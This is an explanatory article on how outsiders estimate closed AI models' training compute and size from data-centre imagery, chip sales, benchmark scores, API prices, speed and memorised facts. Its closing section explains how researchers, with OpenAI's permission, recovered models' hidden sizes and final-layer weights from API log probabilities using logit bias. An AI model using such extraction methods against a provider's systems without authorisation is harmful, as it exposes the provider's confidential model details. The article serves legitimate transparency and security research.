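To estimate the number of chips from cooling capacity, Epoch AI first divides the capacity by an overhead factor, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The result is the power available to the computing equipment. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 watts including its share of the server, network and other equipment, so 100 megawatts of this power can run about 69,000 H100s. At that rate, the 40,000 to 100,000 chips in the GPT-4.5 estimate need 58 to 145 megawatts.

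Other records can confirm or correct the count. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how large. Developers often size these generators to power the whole site, though this is less reliable at the largest sites. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

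Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the same cases it uses to check it. The worst errors come from misreading the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which is impossible for its size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

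Outsiders will find these readings of satellite images hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method without detailed instructions for analysing the images.

Chip deliveries set another upper limit on training compute, because a developer cannot train on chips that nobody has made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses sales figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing had a total power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. This gives about 384,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, a unit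 that converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 506,000 for the same date, and the two methods agree to within about 6% for the end of 2025.

Spending and power capacity agree less well for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, according to a leaked OpenAI memo. Anthropic may rent cheaper chips or have added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

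These totals help check the GPT-4.5 estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If the fleet grew steadily through the end of 2024, it had reached about 200,000 by the middle of that year, when GPT-4.5 was in training. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips would then have used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. The upper end seems hard to manage for a company that was also serving ChatGPT, and a cluster of 300,000 would have been impossible.

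A data center's capacity gives only an upper limit on the computing used for training there. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) calculates that a single site could complete that many runs every month. No developer trains twenty flagship models a month, so most of the capacity must go to something else. According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. Satellite images cannot show which of these a building is used for, and outsiders often don't know which company is renting it. Sites also rarely run at full power. Epoch AI puts their average power use at 60% to 80% of capacity.

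### Working backwards from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. An investigator can therefore start from a score and ask how much compute usually produces it. Epoch AI calls this imputation and does it in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute.
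3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers across all the benchmarks.

The curve is S-shaped because scores start near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. The flattening makes it hard to estimate compute from high scores, because a few badly worded questions could change a score by one point, and near the top one point corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose a benchmark's curve passes through 50% at 1e24 FLOP and 88% at 1e25. A model that scores 51% instead of 50% would need about 5% more compute, but one that scores 99% instead of 98% would need more than twice as much.

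To test the method's accuracy, Epoch AI left out one model with known compute at a time and estimated its compute from the others. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP against a true value of 3.8e25, which is too low by a factor of about 1.5. It gave 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0e24.

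The error in the DeepSeek estimate may be an early example of how imputation fails as algorithms improve. If a developer finds a way to reach the same scores with a third of the compute, a curve fitted to older models will give an estimate that is three times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But efficiency kept improving, and Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model. It also does not use the method for models trained to reason at length before answering, because they perform better for the same training compute.

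Compute figures imputed from test scores are also useless for studying how compute affects performance. If a researcher includes them in a plot of scores against compute, those points will lie close to the curve whatever the models' true compute, so the relationship will look tighter than it is. They also hide progress in algorithms, because an efficient model will appear to have used a lot of compute. Anyone trying to separate the effects of compute from those of better methods has to leave these models out. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter them.

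Imputation and hardware give different estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores, whereas the hardware ranges give about 2.5e26. Better algorithms cannot explain the gap, because they would have made the imputed figure too high, and it is about four times lower. Perhaps GPT-4.5 scored badly for a model that used so much compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, Epoch AI's Josh You said he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. The hardware figure is probably closer. The largest model in the accuracy test used 3.8e25 FLOP, so imputing a figure for GPT-4.5 requires extending the curves well past the models that tested them. In its note on Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3, which it lists at 4.6e26 FLOP.

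### GPT-5 and the problem of reinforcement learning

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. Transformer noted that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining if it had followed that pattern. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5e25 FLOP, a twentieth of that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 was probably the first in the series to use less compute than its immediate predecessor.

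The argument rests mostly on OpenAI's incentives. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Then they found ways to use far more reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason through problems. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model trained this way could match an older one while using a tenth as much pretraining compute. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, and it was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments.

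Reinforcement learning also makes the compute estimate much less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much OpenAI did. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed it took anywhere from 1% to 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that used 1% as much compute as pretraining in September 2024 would have used as much as pretraining by May 2025 and more than five times as much by August.

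Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5's pretraining took 4e25 FLOP. If reinforcement learning took 30% as much, the total is 5.2e25. If it took the same amount, the total is 8e25. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months for eleven full months, the total would be about 2.6e26, which matches the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. So the claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on OpenAI having fallen well short of that growth rate. Epoch AI gives decent reasons to think it did, including a shortage of suitable training tasks and of compute for the experiments needed to make them work.

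Knowing the chips and the time would help less for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because a model spends much of its time in reinforcement learning writing attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Between the lowest figure, 1%, and the highest, 20%, the estimated number of operations for the same chip-hours could differ by a factor of twenty.

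If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it also isn't clear whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's. Epoch AI raises this question but doesn't answer it.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

The 90% ranges that Epoch AI attaches to its database entries correspond to three named grades. The grades are half an order of magnitude apart, which explains the factor of 31.

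| Grade | True value should lie within a factor of | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the inputs, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 | Something important is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | The hardware and training time are themselves estimates |

MedBERT is a medical language model whose developers reported training it on one V100 for a week. They did not give the number format or say whether they used the chip's fastest circuits, and those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Its entry therefore gets the middle grade instead of the top one.

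Each entry has a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size together, set by whichever is least certain. A good compute estimate can therefore carry a poor grade because the size of the training dataset is unknown. Labels also differ between pages. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, but Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which also uses Speculative for the least certain entries, grades GPT-4 one step higher, as "Low-precision".

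The grades are much wider than the ranges that come from multiplying inputs. For GPT-4.5, combining the uncertainties in chips, days and utilisation gives a 90% interval of about a factor of 2.2 on training compute, which would fit inside the top grade. But under Epoch AI's rules the estimate would probably be Speculative, because both the hardware and the duration are inferred. The wider grade seems to reflect the uncertainty better, because the factor of 2.2 covers errors in the size of the Goodyear cluster but not the possibility that OpenAI also trained the model somewhere else.

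### The final run and everything else

In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. News coverage often gave this as the cost of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. TechSpot reported that the claim of such a low training cost cut Nvidia's market value by a record $600 billion in a day. Many people concluded that the figure must be false.

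The figure of about $5.6 million holds up well as the cost of the final run. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and needing 3.7 days for each trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculated from this that 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The remaining $0.3 million or so presumably paid for the stages after pretraining.

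Counting operations provides a check on the reported chip-hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. The reported chip-hours could have delivered 9.5e24 FLOP at the H800's 16-bit peak, which implies a utilisation of 35%. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, and utilisation is 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Both figures are plausible for these chips. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

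Critics mostly asked how much DeepSeek had spent in total. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's server figure as $1.3 billion and explains that the $6 million figure leaves out research and infrastructure. In a press report excerpted by Tsai (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He said that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training.

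He was right about that, but the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of servers that last for years and that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, an affiliated investment firm that also used them for trading, so it isn't the cost of V3 either. A fairer comparison uses rental prices for both the training run and the fleet. SemiAnalysis attributed about 50,000 chips to DeepSeek. Renting them all for the 55 days of V3's pretraining, at $2 an hour each, would have cost about $130 million. On that basis, the run used about 4% of the fleet, compared with the third of 1% you get by dividing the headline numbers.

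Other developers also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Part of that total is a guess, because the reports said some research costs were spread over "multiple years" without giving a number, and Epoch assumed two years. Denain and Wu put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of the total, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. They estimated 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, using filings from the two Chinese developers, which went public in January 2026. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released.

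A model can therefore cost more to develop than another even if its final run is smaller. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These are shares of spending, though, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs and restart failed jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

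## Estimating model size from price, speed and memorised facts

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's parameter count without a leak. Price and speed depend largely on how many parameters the chips read for each token, so they are mostly evidence about active parameters. Recall of obscure facts depends on everything the model has stored, so it is better evidence about the total number of parameters.

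### Why larger models are slower and dearer

GPT-4's speed put an upper limit on how many active parameters it could have, because the chips have to read all of them from memory for each token. With only a few users, reading them takes longer than the arithmetic, so the model's speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chips can read per second.

Companies serve many users in a batch so that the chips can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving a model without batching can cost a thousand times more. But larger batches slow each user down, because every conversation adds arithmetic and its own stored context for the chips to read. In Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel gives a hypothetical example in which the same hardware serves either 100 users at 10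 tokens per second each or one user at a few hundred.

A developer can therefore sell one model at several speeds and prices. Patel notes that Anthropic charges far more for the fast mode of Claude Code than for the regular mode. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the whole trade-off between speed and cost, allowing for arithmetic, memory, and the network between chips. A much simpler calculation is enough to show which assumptions matter.

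### A worked example

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million output tokens and runs its model on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip can read about 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the server can read about 38.4 trillion. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts the cost of an H200 at $3 an hour, which makes the server $24 an hour. Suppose also that half the price is profit, ten users share the server, and each parameter takes up one byte.

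1. After profit, $5 has to pay for a million tokens. At $24 an hour, the server must produce 4.8 million tokens an hour, or 1,333 per second.
2. Divided among ten users, that is 133 tokens per second each.
3. The chips therefore read the parameters 133 times per second. Dividing 38.4 trillion bytes by 133 gives 288 billion bytes per reading, or 288 billion parameters.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

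| Change | Implied parameters | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 billion | 133 |
| Profit is 20% of the price | 461 billion | 83 |
| Profit is 80% of the price | 115 billion | 333 |
| 5 users | 144 billion | 267 |
| 20 users | 576 billion | 67 |
| 16-bit parameters | 144 billion | 133 |
| 4-bit parameters | 576 billion | 133 |

Changing any one assumption from its lowest to its highest value changes the estimate by a factor of four. Together, the assumptions change it by a factor of 64, from 29 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters, so price alone gives very little information about a model's size.

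Speed narrows the estimate much more than price does. If customers measure 133 tokens per second, the third step gives 288 billion bytes, regardless of the profit or the number of users. Only the number format is still unknown, which leaves a range of 144 to 576 billion parameters. Price is then useful mainly for checking the hardware. A developer could get the same speed from a model twice as large by using sixteen chips, but it would need twice as many users or a smaller profit to pay for them.

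On real servers, this estimate can be too high or too low. Chips do not reach their full bandwidth, and at 60% of it the estimate falls to 173 billion. Many developers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single reading. If each reading yields two tokens on average, the estimate doubles.

With a mixture of experts, the estimate falls between the active parameter count and the total. Different users' tokens go to different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that anyone in the batch needs. If a model has 16 experts and sends each token to two of them at random, ten users will need about 12 of the 16. The 288 billion would then be much closer to the total than to the number active for any one token.

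Erdil's 2024 article estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has around 400 billion parameters, but this depends on an assumption about Anthropic's profit margin. Anthropic was charging $15 per million output tokens and serving the model at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil calculated that a very well-optimised server might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil thought Anthropic probably charged a large markup, and so concluded that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4. If Anthropic was selling at cost, Sonnet could have been several times larger than the estimate.

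### Fitting a curve to prices

An investigator can estimate a model's size without considering hardware, by using the relationship between price and size among models whose size is known. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti did this in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, using a public database of about 276 models as it stood in April 2026. They fitted a power law, which is a straight line when price and size are both plotted on logarithmic scales. They used input token prices because output prices for reasoning models seemed noisier.

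The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.46 across all years, which means that size accounts for a little under half of the variation in price. Separate fits for each year gave 0.53 for 2024, 0.45 for 2025 and 0.58 for 2026. Premoli and colleagues then inverted the yearly curves to estimate size from price.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.23 to 12 trillion |
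| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,000,000 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues say that the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong. No other model in their data was priced anywhere near it, and they suggest that OpenAI was charging extra for a premium product. They consider the other figures plausible as orders of magnitude, though that seems too generous.

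GPT-5.2 costs less than GPT-5.4, but its estimated size is more than six times larger because its December 2025 release put it on the 2025 curve. On that curve, estimated size rises with roughly the cube of the price, so doubling the price makes the estimate about eight times larger. On the 2026 curve, it rises with the square. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 a month later at the same price, the estimate would have been about 5.6 trillion parameters instead of 74 trillion.

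Those curves are steep partly because Premoli and colleagues fitted price as a function of size and then inverted the result. When the points scatter this much, inverting exaggerates how fast size rises with price. Fitting size directly to price in the same 2026 data would give an exponent of about 1.2 (the inverted exponent of 2 multiplied by the R² of 0.58).

Markups probably push the estimates up as well. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price fairly close to the cost of running it. A closed developer has no rival selling the same model, and it has research to pay for. If a closed model costs three times as much as an open one of the same size, the 2026 curve will overestimate its size by a factor of nine.

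### Testing how many facts a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it has memorised. A capable model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't deduce the year a small Indonesian polytechnic opened. It has to have stored that fact, which takes parameters. Li cites estimates from earlier experiments that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

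This capacity limit cannot give a useful estimate directly, because Li's questions only sample what a model knows. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so the answers to 1,400 such questions would fit into several thousand parameters. Inferring a model's parameter count from its answers therefore requires a fit to models of known size.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). Many of the harder ones ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Six "landmark" models of increasing size determine the tiers. For example, a question goes into the fourth tier if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six can answer.

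In the April 2026 version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer that gave a researcher's field without good evidence scored a half. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the seven tiers. For 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best straight line was:

**score = 13.2% + 14.7% × log₁₀(parameters in billions)**

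Each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points to the score, and the fit has an R² of 0.917. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which is 58.7 points above the fit's constant of 13.2. Dividing 58.7 by 14.7 gives 3.99, and 10 to the power 3.99 is about 9,800. Size is measured in billions of parameters, so the estimate is about 9.8 trillion. Li's own estimate is 9.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

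To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.59, and 88% were within a factor of three, which is much better than the price regression. These figures probably overstate the accuracy for closed models, because Li first removed open models that refused too often or that post-training had damaged, and nobody can screen closed models so thoroughly. Even among the models Li kept, the method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size.

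The size estimates for the largest closed models are also extrapolations. At 9.7 trillion parameters, GPT-5.5 would be six times the size of the largest model in the fit. A change of just one percentage point in the score changes the estimated size by 17%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 2.4 trillion parameters when it answers immediately and 5.3 trillion when it reasons first, though its weights are presumably the same in both modes. Li's main table used the higher score.

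Refusals, by contrast, make the method underestimate a model's size. It puts Claude Haiku 4.5 at 65 billion parameters, less than half its estimate of 158 billion for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li attributes this to the newer model being more likely to answer "I don't know".

The method has one advantage over estimates from ordinary benchmarks, which become less accurate as developers learn to get higher scores from smaller models. Li compared 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026 and found that, at a given size, newer models recalled no more rare facts than older ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, recall also followed total parameters more closely than active ones, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51. That gap overstates the difference, because most of those models have similar active parameter counts, which leaves little variation to fit. In the leave-one-out test,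 the typical error was 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

### The same answers, scored differently

Two outside researchers re-ran Li's code and found that it did not match the paper. According to the paper, a model that guessed wildly could get a negative score on a hard tier, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Raising their scores flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point at the top corresponded to a larger increase in size.

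They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about researchers who shared a name with someone else. Removing those questions and the floor at zero cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The re-analysts took the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on the scoring method, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

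The corrected line fits the open models less well, with an R² of about 0.82, and Li had chosen the original penalty because it gave the best fit. But when the two researchers subtracted only a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, R² rose to 0.925, slightly above Li's original figure, and the estimated sizes of closed models still seemed quite low to them.

Li replied publicly that the paper had been a knowingly premature release, which an AI agent had largely produced in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. A later revision of the paper uses cleaned questions and 93 open models, and gives the results under several scoring rules:

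| Points lost for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² on open models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot occur | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | Raised to zero | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 | Kept | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| 1 | Raised to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | Kept | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |

The rules in the third and fourth rows fit the open models almost equally well, yet one gives an estimate 1.6 times the other. Closed models differ from open ones in how often they guess, so a good fit on open models cannot show which rule is right for closed models. Li now uses no penalty, arguing that this leaves nothing to tune. That is a sensible way to prevent a researcher from steering the estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong.

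The scoring rule can change which of two models looks larger. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With two points off for each wrong answer, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the one for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, because GPT-4.1 guesses at facts it hasn't memorised, whereas Opus 4.7 tends to refuse.

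### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, avoids judging answers altogether. Nikolić gave each model short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The fragments were 4 to 24 tokens long, with 100 of each length from each text. Larger models tend to know these texts better. (Memorised passages can also be evidence of what was in the training data, but here every model has presumably seen the texts.)

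Nikolić turns the results into a minimum size in two ways. The first fits a curve relating size to overall accuracy across 19 dense open models (R² of 0.95). When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so Nikolić uses half the estimate as the minimum. The second method compares the closed model with each dense model, text by text. If the closed model does significantly better than a dense model with 111 billion parameters, Nikolić infers that it has at least 111 billion. The final bound is the higher of the two minimums.

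The words "lower bound" suggest a proof, but this one depends on several assumptions:

- Every developer's training data contained the famous texts about equally often.
- Size affects recall of them more than anything else about the training does.
- A mixture of experts remembers no more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

Some evidence supports the first. Models largely agreed on which famous texts were easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts. This shows that the texts have a similar order of familiarity across models, but a developer that repeated all the classics ten times in its training data would leave that order unchanged and still make its model look larger.

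Such a model could make the lower bound wrong. Refusals, heavy fine-tuning or deliberate removal of the texts would make a model look smaller, so the lower bound would still be valid but less useful. Nikolić also excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off, because reasoning before answering might improve their guesses.

The lower bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested, but they were often far below the true total, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. Sixteen successes are too few to rule out an occasional failure, because a method that failed one time in ten would still pass all 16 tests almost a fifth of the time. Among the dense models, roughly one in ten "larger than" verdicts was wrong. Nikolić keeps the highest bound that any comparison produces, so a single wrong verdict can make the final bound too high.

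For closed models, Nikolić reports lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash and 217 billion for GPT-5.3. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all get the same bound of 111 billion, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its models larger. The shared bound is weak evidence for that, because it means only that all three outperformed the same 111-billion-parameter model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, outperformed it too.

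Three closed models appear in the results of all three methods:

| Model | From price | From obscure facts (April version) | From famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 trillion | 5.3 trillion | At least 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 trillion | 1.7 trillion | At least 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 trillion | 1.0 trillion | At least 111 billion |

The price estimates are about ten times the estimates from memorised facts, and a threefold markup would explain most of that gap. The estimates from facts are probably too high for the largest models. The bounds from famous texts are compatible with all the other estimates in the table, mainly because they rule out so few sizes.

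### How large is GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has not disclosed its size. In December 2024, Epoch AI published the best-known figure, Erdil's estimate of around 200 billion total parameters.

Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o by starting from GPT-4's leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. It served GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second and GPT-4o at 100 to 150. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how quickly and cheaply H200s could run smaller versions of GPT-4. A version about an eighth of the size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o best. Such a reduction was believable because Llama 3.3, an open model with only 70 billion parameters, already beat the original GPT-4 on benchmarks. Erdil warned that the estimate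 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

Li's April 2026 estimate for GPT-4o, based on its recall of obscure facts, was 720 billion parameters, also meant as a total, with a 90% interval of 241 billion to 2.1 trillion. The two estimates differ even more on how GPT-4o compares with GPT-4. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was an eighth the size of GPT-4, but the two models scored about the same on Li's test, which put GPT-4 slightly smaller, at 666 billion.

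If the leak is right, Li's estimate for GPT-4 is too low by a factor of 2.7. Perhaps GPT-4 could have stored more facts than its training supplied, and a much smaller successor learned as many because OpenAI trained it on more text. Erdil says that developers were moving towards smaller models trained for longer at the time. Li finds that newer open models know no more than older ones of the same size, which is evidence against this explanation, but the oldest model in that comparison came out six months after GPT-4.

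Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4o is 111 billion parameters. If that bound is as loose as it is for the open mixture-of-experts models, the total could be anywhere from about 130 billion to a trillion.

Taken at face value, the three results are all compatible with a total of about 240 to 400 billion parameters. The upper end of that range is less certain than it looks, because Erdil scaled GPT-4 down without changing its proportions. An eighth of GPT-4's 280 billion active parameters is 35 billion. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters out of roughly 700 billion, so if GPT-4o had the same ratio, its 35 billion active parameters would imply a total of about 660 billion. The chips would have to read more experts for each batch, which would make the model somewhat more expensive to run, but a total close to Li's figure would no longer be surprising. But OpenAI would have needed such a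 design more than six months before DeepSeek released V3.

None of these methods measured the active parameter count that the compute formula needs, and the 35 billion estimate depends on the assumption that GPT-4o kept GPT-4's proportions.

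## Reading a model's dimensions from API outputs and response times

Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price, speed and quiz scores only by comparing it with other models. In early 2024, two research teams found that they could directly measure one dimension of a closed model, its hidden size, from numbers its API returned. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers with which a model represents each token as it passes through the layers. OpenAI confirmed that one team's results were exactly right, which is rare in this field. Developers then changed their APIs, and the method now works on few closed models.

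### Why the outputs reveal the hidden size

To choose the next token, a model first computes a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is usually only a few thousand. It then uses a single matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Each token has its own row of h fixed weights in the matrix, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying each hidden number by the corresponding weight and adding up the results. All 100,000 scores therefore depend on the same h numbers.

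Suppose that h is 2 and the vocabulary has five words. The score for "cat" is the first hidden number and the score for "dog" is the second. "Sun" gets their sum, "rain" gets twice the first plus the second, and "tea" gets the first minus the second. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | sun | rain | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
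| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

An outsider sees the scores but not the hidden vectors. In every column, the score in row C is twice the score in row A plus the score in row B. Someone who had collected rows A and B could work out these multiples from only the "cat" and "dog" scores in row C, then predict the other three scores. The same method would work for any further prompt.

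The rank of a table is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as h, however many prompts the outsider tries. If the hidden vector had contained three numbers, prompt C would normally have produced a row that was not a combination of the rows for A and B, and the rank would have risen to 3.

Carlini and colleagues prove in general that the rank can never exceed h, and that it equals h as long as the prompts and the matrix together use all h directions. Very occasionally they don't, as with GPT-2 Small, an open model with a hidden size of 768. The measurement gave 757 because the model in effect uses only 757 dimensions. On five other open models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, the measurement was off by at most one.

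Computers round the numbers in real outputs, so, unlike in the toy example, no row is an exact combination of the others and the strict rank keeps rising as outputs are added. Investigators therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the separate directions in which the outputs vary and how much they vary along each. The variation drops steeply to the level of rounding error after the first h directions, but this drop appears only when there are more than h outputs.

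APIs return log probabilities instead of scores. A token's log probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token in that output. This can raise the matrix's rank by at most one, and subtracting each row's average from its entries removes the effect.

### What the two teams measured

The APIs of the time returned log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. But they also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. Both teams used the two features together to reconstruct the missing scores.

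Carlini and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, had OpenAI's permission to measure the hidden sizes of five of its models from API outputs. They found sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for a dollar or two each. For under $20 in total, they also recovered the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish those of the other two models, both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

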